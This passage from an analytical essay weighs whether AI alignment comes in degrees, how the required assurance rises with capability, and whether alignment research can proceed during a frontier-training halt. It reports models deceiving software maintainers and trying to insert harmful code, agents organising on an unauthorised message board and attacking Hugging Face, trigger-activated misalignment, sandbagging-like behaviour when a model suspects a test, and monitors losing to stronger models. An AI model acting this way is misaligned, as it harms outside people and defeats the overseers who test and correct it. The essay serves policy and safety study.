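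Christiano contrasted a corrigible AI with one that has its own copy of human values and cooperates only because cooperation serves those values. If the copy is slightly wrong, the AI has a reason to resist correction, which puts it in conflict with its overseers. A corrigible AI with a small error would instead help to correct it. Researchers would therefore only need to get a system into a broad region from which it would keep improving, and they could treat being inside that region as a yes-or-no property.

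A simple model shows how this could work. Let *e* be the size of a system's remaining error, and suppose that each round of correction multiplies it by *r*. After *n* rounds the error is

*e*ₙ = *r*ⁿ × *e*₀.

If *r* is 0.8, ten rounds shrink the error to about 11% of its original size. If *r* is 1.1, ten rounds increase it to about 259%. The threshold between shrinking and growing error is exactly 1, even though *r* can take any value on either side.

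In this version, the starting error doesn't affect whether the system improves. Christiano's argument depends on it having an effect, because a system that is too far off would resist correction or misuse it. So *r* has to rise with the error. Suppose *r* = 0.5 + *e*, which puts the threshold at an error of 0.5. After ten rounds, a system that starts at 0.49 has an error of about 0.19, while one that starts at 0.51 has an error of about 2.0. A starting error about 4% larger therefore produces a final error more than ten times larger.

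The numbers are invented, but they show how a graded property can have a real threshold. On the first day the two systems are almost equally well aligned, but correction will lead them to different outcomes. Christiano's argument therefore supports the threshold claim more as a claim about consequences than as one about alignment itself.

### Doubts about the region

Correction may not reach the faults that matter most. Suppose a system has ten units of error that its overseers can see and one that they cannot. Each round of correction halves the visible error, but the hidden error grows by 20%, perhaps because training rewards systems that conceal it. After 14 rounds the visible error has almost gone, but the hidden error is nearly 13 units, more than the total at the start. Overseers who measured only the visible error would have calculated a reassuring *r* of 0.5 every time. Kokotajlo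 describes the same pattern when he warns that models may look better with each generation while untestable faults get worse.

This is also why nobody can measure *r* for a real system. Researchers would need to know the whole error before and after a correction, including the motives behind the system's actions, and they have no way to measure that. The value of *r* may also change as systems become more capable. Yudkowsky expects that an AI could seem corrigible while it is weak and then behave quite differently once it is intelligent enough to reconsider the principle it was following. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than serve as a rule that it reconsiders. But he granted that corrigibility learned in training could fail in unfamiliar situations, and that developers would need some other protection against this.

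The region might also be wide in some directions and narrow in others. One commenter on the idea compared a corrigible AI to a space probe that engineers can reprogram by radio. The engineers can recover from almost any software mistake except one that stops the probe from receiving new commands.

Even a system safely inside the region may not end up good enough, because further training can introduce new faults. If each round multiplies the old error by *r* and then adds an amount *c*, the error settles at *c* / (1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, it settles at 5. If the official's limit were 2, this system would never pass, however many rounds of successful correction it went through.

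### Rates of misbehaviour

Developers and outside testers measure properties that come in degrees. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended," and reliability is normally a rate.

These rates differ between models and between tests. UK AISI looked for sabotage of safety research in three Anthropic models from 2025, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, and found none. In April 2026, it reported on a different kind of test, which measured how often models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. An official who saw only the first kind of test might conclude that Anthropic's models do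 not sabotage research, when some of them apparently will occasionally continue it.

A new model can also be better than its predecessor in some areas and worse in others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Refusing to help criminals is only part of acting as developers intend, but even these results don't make clear which model is better aligned. To set a single pass mark, the official would have to decide how much each kind of failure counts.

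Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses some of this variation by separating pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. It says it is "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed. It also lists as a limitation that models' tendencies could change suddenly with scale, so gradual change in the past does not rule out a jump.

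### Sudden changes from narrow training

Researchers have already produced such jumps on a small scale. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The examples had nothing to do with politics, personal advice or the future of AI, yet about 20% of the new model's answers to a set of open questions on such subjects were misaligned. These included recommendations of dangerous acts and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class.

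This spread from one bad habit to conduct in general is called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later found that it could begin abruptly. Over a short stretch of training, the changes inside the models they studied shifted direction, and the models' behaviour changed sharply at the same time.

Emergent misalignment is the best laboratory evidence that alignment can change suddenly. It is still a change in how often a model misbehaves, since the retrained GPT-4o gave acceptable answers about four times in five. But it undermines the assumption that a small change in training produces a small change in behavior. If the official approved a model in March and the company trained it further on a narrow task in April, the March results might no longer apply.

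The research also offers evidence both for and against Christiano's region. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way, so correction can work very well when people know about the fault. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when the question contained a particular marker. Without the marker, the model seemed almost entirely normal, so ordinary tests would have given nobody a reason to correct it.

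### The UK AI Security Institute's investigation

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to interpret a falling rate. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out the most they could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organizations. In the most serious one, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project unrelated to the test and deceived the people who ran the project. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no real-world harm.

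*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for UK AISI, examined the case. The researchers took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on just before it acted, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked, that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still went ahead in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

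Mythos 5 would have passed a test based on its answers about right and wrong but failed one based on its actions while working. Five other models also often went ahead when they said that doing so would harm real people, although the gap between what they said and did was smaller or absent for some of them when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 similar simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them several times. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside its task. For the other runs, it gives the main explanation in the model's reasoning for not doing so.

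| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
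| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have carried on. OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may be part of the reason. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the action was out of bounds or harmful, which is at least the right reason. Opus 4.8's 8% may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.

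Anthropic's models improved from 60% to zero after Mythos 5. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic is more hopeful, and suggests that better alignment training may have contributed.

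Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it does suspect one. If it never suspects a test, the measured rate is 10%. If a later version suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate falls to 1%, but the official should not count this as an improvement because the model would behave just as badly in real use as before.

Models are increasingly likely to suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares figures that Anthropic obtained by looking inside its models during automated audits. Awareness of being in a test shaped a real choice in 32% of audits for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. cheema complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour,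 or even in which direction.

It is unclear whether recognizing a test makes a model misbehave less or more. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests in which Muse Spark, a model from Meta, called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" (traps set to tempt a model into misbehaving) and still took covert actions. A model may also misbehave more freely because it thinks nothing is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate might overstate how often it would misbehave on the real internet.

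More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test for research sabotage whose records the tested models could not reliably distinguish from those of real use. The test found no confirmed sabotage in four models. This is better evidence than a clean result from one that the models recognise as a test. But UK AISI warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and a realistic test that offered no good opportunity for sabotage would miss that.

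### Which of the three claims the evidence supports

The evidence counts against treating alignment as all-or-nothing. Rates of misbehaviour vary between models and tasks, and one model can act differently in the same situation. In the replayed incident, Mythos 5 faced a fixed situation 25 times with an instruction not to attack, and it attacked three times. Whether it would attack was therefore a matter of probability, even with the situation unchanged. This weakens the objection that misbehaviour rates only measure conduct, and that underneath them a system either would or would not betray people at the decisive moment. A more capable system might have more consistent aims, which would strengthen the objection, but nobody has shown such consistency in any existing model.

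Knowledge of alignment also comes in degrees. Anthropic recently raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low," and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cyber incidents. The exception is that a single bad run can prove that a model does not always stay within its limits. Hundreds of clean runs can only make it more likely that it does, since they could all have missed a rarer failure.

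Of the three claims, only the one about consequences may be true, and the evidence for it is indirect. Emergent misalignment shows that a small change in training can have a large effect on conduct, and Christiano's region would be a reason to expect small differences to grow. In the July incident, the consequences still depended on other people, because XenoSpectrum reports that an outside developer spotted the harmful code and the project never accepted it. If nobody could stop the system, a slightly higher rate of misbehaviour might make the difference between safety and catastrophe. No experiment has found the rate at which that would happen, so the official would have to choose a pass mark without knowing how close it was to that rate.

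## Does the required assurance rise with capability?

A pass mark that is right for today's AI systems might be too low for next year's. An AI that fails once in 10,000 tasks may be safe enough to draft letters but far too dangerous to run a power grid. A fixed risk budget gives a rough idea of how much higher the mark would need to be.

### A fixed budget and a moving pass mark

Suppose the official accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. The yearly risk from a system is roughly

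*N* × *f* × *c*,

where *N* is the number of consequential decisions that people leave to the system in a year, *f* is the rate at which it fails seriously on them, and *c* is the chance that nobody can undo such a failure. If *N* is 10,000 and *c* is 1 in 1,000, *f* can be as high as 1 in 10,000. The system would then fail seriously about once a year, and one failure in 1,000 would be permanent.

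People would probably trust a more capable successor with more decisions, and its failures would be harder to reverse if it worked faster and had access to more important things. If *N* and *c* each rise tenfold, *f* must fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000,000. The table adds a third generation. Its last column gives the number of tests a system would have to pass without failure for the official to be 95% confident that *f* was low enough, assuming the tests resemble real use.

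| Decisions a year (*N*) | Chance that a failure is permanent (*c*) | Highest acceptable failure rate (*f*) | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The numbers are illustrative, since there is no agreed way to count consequential decisions or estimate *c*. But they show that the official can keep the same risk budget for years and still have to demand a much lower failure rate from each new generation. The budget may also have to shrink. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe while a system is in use, and recommends much lower limits for the worst outcomes, such as humanity's permanent loss of power.

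A company could avoid some of this by letting the new system make fewer decisions, or by having people approve any irreversible action. The company would then lose some of the benefits of a more capable system, and the restrictions would have to hold even if the system tried to get around them.

The formula can badly understate the risk when failures are connected. In the first row of the table, the system fails about once a year on average. If all copies of a model share a fault, that average could come from 99 years without a failure and one year with 100 failures at once. People might be able to reverse any one of those failures but not all of them together. The yearly risk would then be 1 in 100, which is ten times the budget.

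It is even more misleading if the system chooses when to fail. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 decisions are irreversible and people can easily undo the rest. A system that fails at random will get one of those 10 wrong about once in 1,000 years. A system with the same overall failure rate that fails only on the irreversible decisions would have about a 65% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. If the hardest alignment problems appear only in systems whose failures are unrecoverable, as MIRI expects in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, *f* would tend to rise along with *c*.

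### Why aviation and nuclear power could fix their figures

Some dangerous industries have numerical limits on risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites two from the United States: a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour for aircraft, and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the second limit would allow about one such accident a century.

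Regulators could set these figures in advance because the technology changed slowly. A new airliner works much like the last one, and engineers can test its parts separately and compare the results with millions of hours of flight. The worst plausible crash does not become a hundred times worse with each new model. An aircraft also behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A government could still fix the risk budget in law, as it does for reactors, but it would have to keep revising the failure rate that the budget implies.

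Engels and colleagues also mention a case with no record of earlier accidents. In a story they call apocryphal, the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000. Physicists could at least calculate that risk from laws they had tested elsewhere, but no comparable theory exists for calculating the chance that a new AI system will escape human control.

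### From inability to trustworthiness

A more capable system may also need a different kind of argument for its safety. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is an infant. The AI could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: the robber is in jail. The AI might be able to cause a catastrophe if it were free, but its restrictions prevent it.
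- Trustworthiness: the robber does not steal. The AI could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended.
- Deference: the head of the security company says the diamond is safe. An AI adviser with better judgement than human regulators vouches for the system.

They expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful. For an inability argument, testers choose tasks an AI must be able to do before it could cause the harm, such as answering basic questions about making a bioweapon. They then train the AI on human demonstrations of those tasks. If it still fails, it probably cannot cause the harm either, and if it also fails much easier versions, there is a comfortable safety margin. Clymer and colleagues consider this strong evidence but doubt that it will work for long. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities,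 such as earning money and copying itself across the internet.

An inability argument shows that *c* in the formula is close to zero, so *f* hardly matters. Control keeps *N* and *c* low. A trustworthiness argument has to show that *f* itself is low, including on the few decisions where a failure would be permanent. Developers would need to test the system reliably in a wide range of situations, explain why it will keep behaving well in new ones, and rule out that it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought this would probably take fundamental research advances. They rated sixteen possible arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful AI, and none received the top rating on all three.

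The first stage has since ended for at least one kind of harm. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that existing systems seemed utterly incapable of causing a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that its model Astra, given the right tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI can no longer argue that its best model is too weak to seriously damage computer networks, so it has to rely on safeguards and on the model's behaviour.

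Control arguments may soon stop working in some areas. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) examines the risk that an AI will manipulate the people around it. A control argument assumes that human testers can find attacks at least as good as any the AI could devise. That assumption becomes hard to justify once the AI is about as persuasive as human experts. Developers would then have to argue that the AI would not use its persuasive ability against them.

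Researchers have worked out what a full safety case based on control should contain, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody has yet demonstrated one. An official who demanded a trustworthiness argument today would therefore be asking for a harder kind of safety case before anyone had completed a control-based one.

### Requirements tied to capability levels

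Companies already accept that requirements should rise with capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests frontier models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies and conditions for halting development in eight. METR's template for smaller developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, would require a developer whose model could automate AI research to make a safety case based on inability, control or alignment before using the model, even internally.

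Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) follows the same progression that Clymer and colleagues describe. Once an AI could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, the policy recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the AI will not do so. At first this argument can be fairly simple and rest mainly on what the AI cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably also need to rely on restrictions, monitoring and evidence that the AI is not inclined to deceive people.

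An AI reaches the policy's last threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. At this threshold, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards," because AI systems might have produced much of the evidence and might have manipulated it. The policy sets no maximum failure rate and no separate threshold for superintelligence. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that an AI has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It has found lists of controls for future systems too rigid. It also cannot commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

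The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches High in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. But a commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the framework did not yet specify the response to Critical. Astra became the first model at that level less than a year and a half later. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework as Astra approached the threshold and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing costs. OpenAI was therefore still working out its requirements for the top level when it had a model that might need them.

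OpenAI also adjusts its safeguards to how widely it deploys a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment after release. This fits the formula, since *N* is likely to grow at each stage.

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment. According to METR's description of version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework, each level is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. An official can use the levels to determine when extra safeguards become necessary, but not how reliable a system far above the minimum has to be.

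OpenAI has since proposed that all developers follow shared rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

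### Oversight across a capability gap

If people cannot check a superhuman system's work, weaker AI systems they trust might do it for them. Engels and colleagues measured how well this works in four games. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping.

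They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent normally has about a 9% chance of winning. From the results, they estimated how often overseers would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimates allow for oversight in several steps, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

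| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Who gains more from greater general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | The overseer |
| Mafia | 13.5% | The overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | The system being overseen |
| Wargames | 9.4% | The overseer |

The success rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Even an overseer that stopped half of all serious failures would only halve *f*, and the earlier example required a hundredfold reduction.

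These games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models were playing roles assigned by researchers. The percentages are projections from curves fitted to the results. The percentages are better evidence that a wider capability gap makes oversight harder than of how often oversight would fail in practice. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites research with a similar finding, that stronger models deceived weaker supervisors more as the gap between them grew.

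A more capable model is not always a better monitor, either. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models on a warning sign that a 20-line program could detect perfectly. The models averaged 60.9%, and the more capable ones did not clearly do better, although a test of nine models could only reveal a large difference. They scored almost 100% when told what to compare. Better instructions can therefore help a great deal, but only when people already know what the monitor should look for.

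### Whether the means rise faster than the bar

Stronger AI also gives people better tools for alignment and monitoring, so a stricter requirement could still become easier to meet. Suppose a company's first system fails once in 20,000 decisions, half the rate allowed in the first row of the earlier table. If better tools reduce this to once in 5 million for the next generation, that system will fail at a fifth of the rate the second row allows. If they reduce it only to once in 200,000, the new system will fail at five times the allowed rate, even though it is ten times more reliable than the first.

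The games offer some support for the optimistic case. In three of the four, overseers gained more from general ability than the systems they oversaw, so progress could favour oversight if the gap between the two stayed small. Engels and colleagues found that overseeing in several small steps usually worked better than in one large step in those games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a way to use this in training, in which a critic challenges a stronger model's answer before a weaker judge rates it.

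But oversight tools may not improve fast enough, even with far more effort. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a race between AI capability and oversight. In one example, developers move more and more research effort from capability to oversight. This prevents runaway growth in capability, but oversight still grows only about as fast as the square root of capability. By the time capability has grown 10,000-fold, 99% of the effort is going into oversight, which has improved only about 140-fold. This result depends on assuming that oversight research gets harder quickly as it advances, and nobody knows whether it does. The paper recommends measuring how quickly it gets harder, as well as how much is spent on oversight.

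If a company uses its latest AI to check that the next one is safe, the result is only as trustworthy as the AI that did the checking. An older, weaker model may be easier to trust, but the capability gap between it and the new model is wider. Better AI tools therefore help the official most when people can check the results independently, such as when an AI finds a security flaw that engineers can reproduce.

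Companies also have to use the tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automating that research could widen the gap by creating more work to check, or narrow it if AI helps with the checking. But a company that could oversee its systems well might not do so because of the expense or delay, or through negligence. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier company using in production the methods developed for overseeing stronger systems. An official would therefore have to judge an application by the oversight the company actually carries out, whatever its tools could achieve.

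## Can alignment be solved while frontier training is stopped?

Under a full-solution condition, the official must refuse every application until researchers know how to align a superintelligence. If they can learn this only by studying systems more capable than today's, the halt prevents the research that could end it.

This objection came up in public in September 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, citing the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Patel replied on X that pausing right then would make an AI takeover more likely. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that he accepted that a pause might be important at some point, but asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support one to ensure that the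 AI systems about to set off an intelligence explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned and able to align their successors.

Supporters of a permanent ban can argue that no research is necessary, but supporters of a full-solution condition depend on research because their halt ends only if it succeeds. Patel's standard is closer to a next-step condition. It would put the pause just before those systems start work, when researchers could examine them directly.

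### Why the research might need stronger models

Some kinds of misbehaviour appear only once systems are capable enough. In the Hugging Face case, according to Tech Times UK, about 1,200 agents got onto a message board they were not authorised to use and exchanged about 70,000 messages over a week in July. About 700 of them then took part in the attack. Patel described agents that set up hierarchies and knowingly sacrificed themselves for shared goals. Researchers could not have studied this in 2023, because no models then could organise themselves this way.

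UK AISI's simulated scenarios suggest a similar pattern over a shorter period. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, but the next two OpenAI models in the investigation sometimes did. If OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5.5, researchers would have had no examples of this behaviour to study from its models in these scenarios.

Opponents of a pause also point to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on. So they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran small reinforcement learning experiments. This is good evidence that having some models is better than having none, but much weaker evidence that researchers who already have the models of 2026 also need those of 2028.

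If stronger models do make the research more productive, a pause should come late. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for such a pause if governments fail to agree on a global one. The leading safety-minded companies would stop just short of superintelligence and do alignment research with their most advanced systems for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allowed, which might be two months or six. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and thinks a global pause offers the best chance of survival, but finds it hard to think of a better fallback.

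A late pause gives researchers the best systems to study but very little time, and it may also be harder to arrange. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) accepts that an immediate pause would be difficult but expects a pause at human level to be harder, because companies and governments would have more to give up by then and AI systems might be better at resisting it.

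There is also a limit to what researchers can learn from stronger models. If the worst faults appear only in systems able to take over, as Yudkowsky expects, nobody can safely study those faults, whether or not training is halted. A halt does prevent researchers from studying models that are stronger than today's but weaker than the first dangerous one. They could learn more about the dangerous model from these than from today's models, but any new model they train might turn out to be the first dangerous one.

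### What researchers could learn from existing models

The post *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios* argues that a plan to do the alignment science during a pause would fail. One commenter disagreed, partly because a pause would apply only to the frontier, so today's AI systems could keep running.

Researchers still understand little about existing models. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they can sometimes find and activate features inside a model associated with particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice. Developers have also failed to stop models from lying to users, exploiting flaws in how they are scored, and obeying prompts designed to bypass their restrictions. MIRI considers these problems far easier than aligning a superintelligence, and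 researchers could work on all of them for years without a new frontier model. *We're not ready*, a 2023 post about pausing, said that people could already learn a huge amount from the models available then.

MIRI's draft treaty would leave much alignment research legal. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. People could keep running existing models on monitored chips and retrain them with up to 10²³ FLOP. Theoretical work needs little or no computing power.

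Researchers use retraining to build deliberately misaligned models and test remedies for them. As a rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a fragment of text). Retraining a trillion-parameter model on 2,400 examples of 2,000 tokens each would therefore take about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per pass, so researchers could make more than 300 passes before they needed approval.

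Access to the best models could be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Outsiders cannot look inside a company's best models or retrain them unless the company lets them. If a halt did not change this, most of the world's researchers might spend years studying much weaker models.

The supply of researchers is another constraint, although a halt could free some people. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company that stops capability research should move those staff to alignment and products instead of simply firing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think even the best human researchers are not intelligent enough to solve alignment. They would use the halt to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people.

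Carlsmith expects alignment research by enhanced humans to take more than a decade if the enhancement relies on changes to the biological brain. Scientists would have to make the enhancement work, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. A faithful copy of a human brain running on a computer could think faster and exist in many copies, but he believes the technology is still quite far away and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Neither route needs a stronger AI model, so a halt on frontier training would not block either one, but governments might have to maintain the halt for decades.

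A halt to frontier training could do a lot of good even if research never met the condition that alignment be fully solved. Carlsmith roughly estimates that further delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

### Letting existing AI systems do the research

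Existing AI systems might supply the labour that alignment research lacks. If they can do most of the work of aligning later systems, researchers need a lot of computing power to run them but no further frontier training.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports an experiment on a narrow task, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to behave better. With about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model came close to the alignment scores of the released Opus 4.8. Published methods for open models use 100 to 1,000 times as much data for their alignment stages.

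The scores covered only ten kinds of failure, such as deceiving or flattering users. People had already described these failures and written tests for them, so the experiment does not show that an AI system could discover a new kind. The paper also describes a form of cheating in which a method secretly uses the test data and still passes the required automated review.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied AI agents that design benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and found that humans were still crucial, particularly for coming up with ideas. The agents were also not good enough at finding cheating in research. Running more copies of such an agent would speed up experiments, but it might not produce the new ideas that aligning a superintelligence probably requires.

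MIRI doubts automated alignment research for two reasons. First, early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would bring more risk of catastrophe. Second, the early systems may not be aligned or controllable enough to do useful work, and people would struggle to justify confidence that they were.

A halt makes the first problem worse in one way, because researchers could not replace an inadequate system with a better one. But a system that is too slow to help during a race might be fast enough for a 20-year halt. The second problem becomes easier, because researchers could spend those years testing the same few models instead of starting again with every release. The prospects for automated alignment research during a halt therefore depend on whether today's models are merely slow at it or incapable of the hardest parts.

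AI agents doing alignment research could mislead people without trying to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as the system's honesty in tests, and judge how much these reveal about its alignment. AI agents could produce far more of this evidence than people do, and their errors would probably be harder to find.

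Many of their studies might also share the same error. Suppose that 100 studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. The chance that they all miss it is practically zero if their errors are independent, but 10% if the errors all come from one shared assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong. The official might still find 100 studies more convincing than one. A halt would give people more time to check the studies, but the agents could also produce more of them in that time.

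Some researchers expect the solution to come from AI systems that do not exist yet. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few model generations. After that, the hope is that AI systems will find the answer during the intelligence explosion. A halt would prevent the explosion, so people would have to find the answer with the models they already had.

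### What a halt would have to permit

A requirement that alignment be fully solved can be met only if the halt leaves researchers enough resources to solve it. Most of the resources they need could also make AI more capable.

| Research | Treatment under MIRI's draft | How it could raise capability |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and study of models' internals | Legal unless it would materially advance superintelligence | It could suggest better ways to train models |
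| Running existing models as researchers | Legal on monitored chips | The same models could do capability research |
| Retraining existing models | Needs approval above 10²² FLOP and is illegal above 10²³ | Models that follow intentions better are more useful |
| Training new models | Needs approval above 10²² FLOP and is illegal above 10²⁴ | New methods could produce more capable models |

Carlsmith adds that a halt that relies on automated alignment research has to provide enough computing power to run the AI researchers and access to sufficiently capable models. MIRI wrote its draft in 2025, when it was not obvious that existing models could bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Scher and colleagues warned that once a system could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as training. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that agents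 can now attempt long AI research projects from start to finish. Inspectors might therefore have to distinguish agents working on alignment from agents working on capabilities, even if both were running similar experiments on the same kind of chips.

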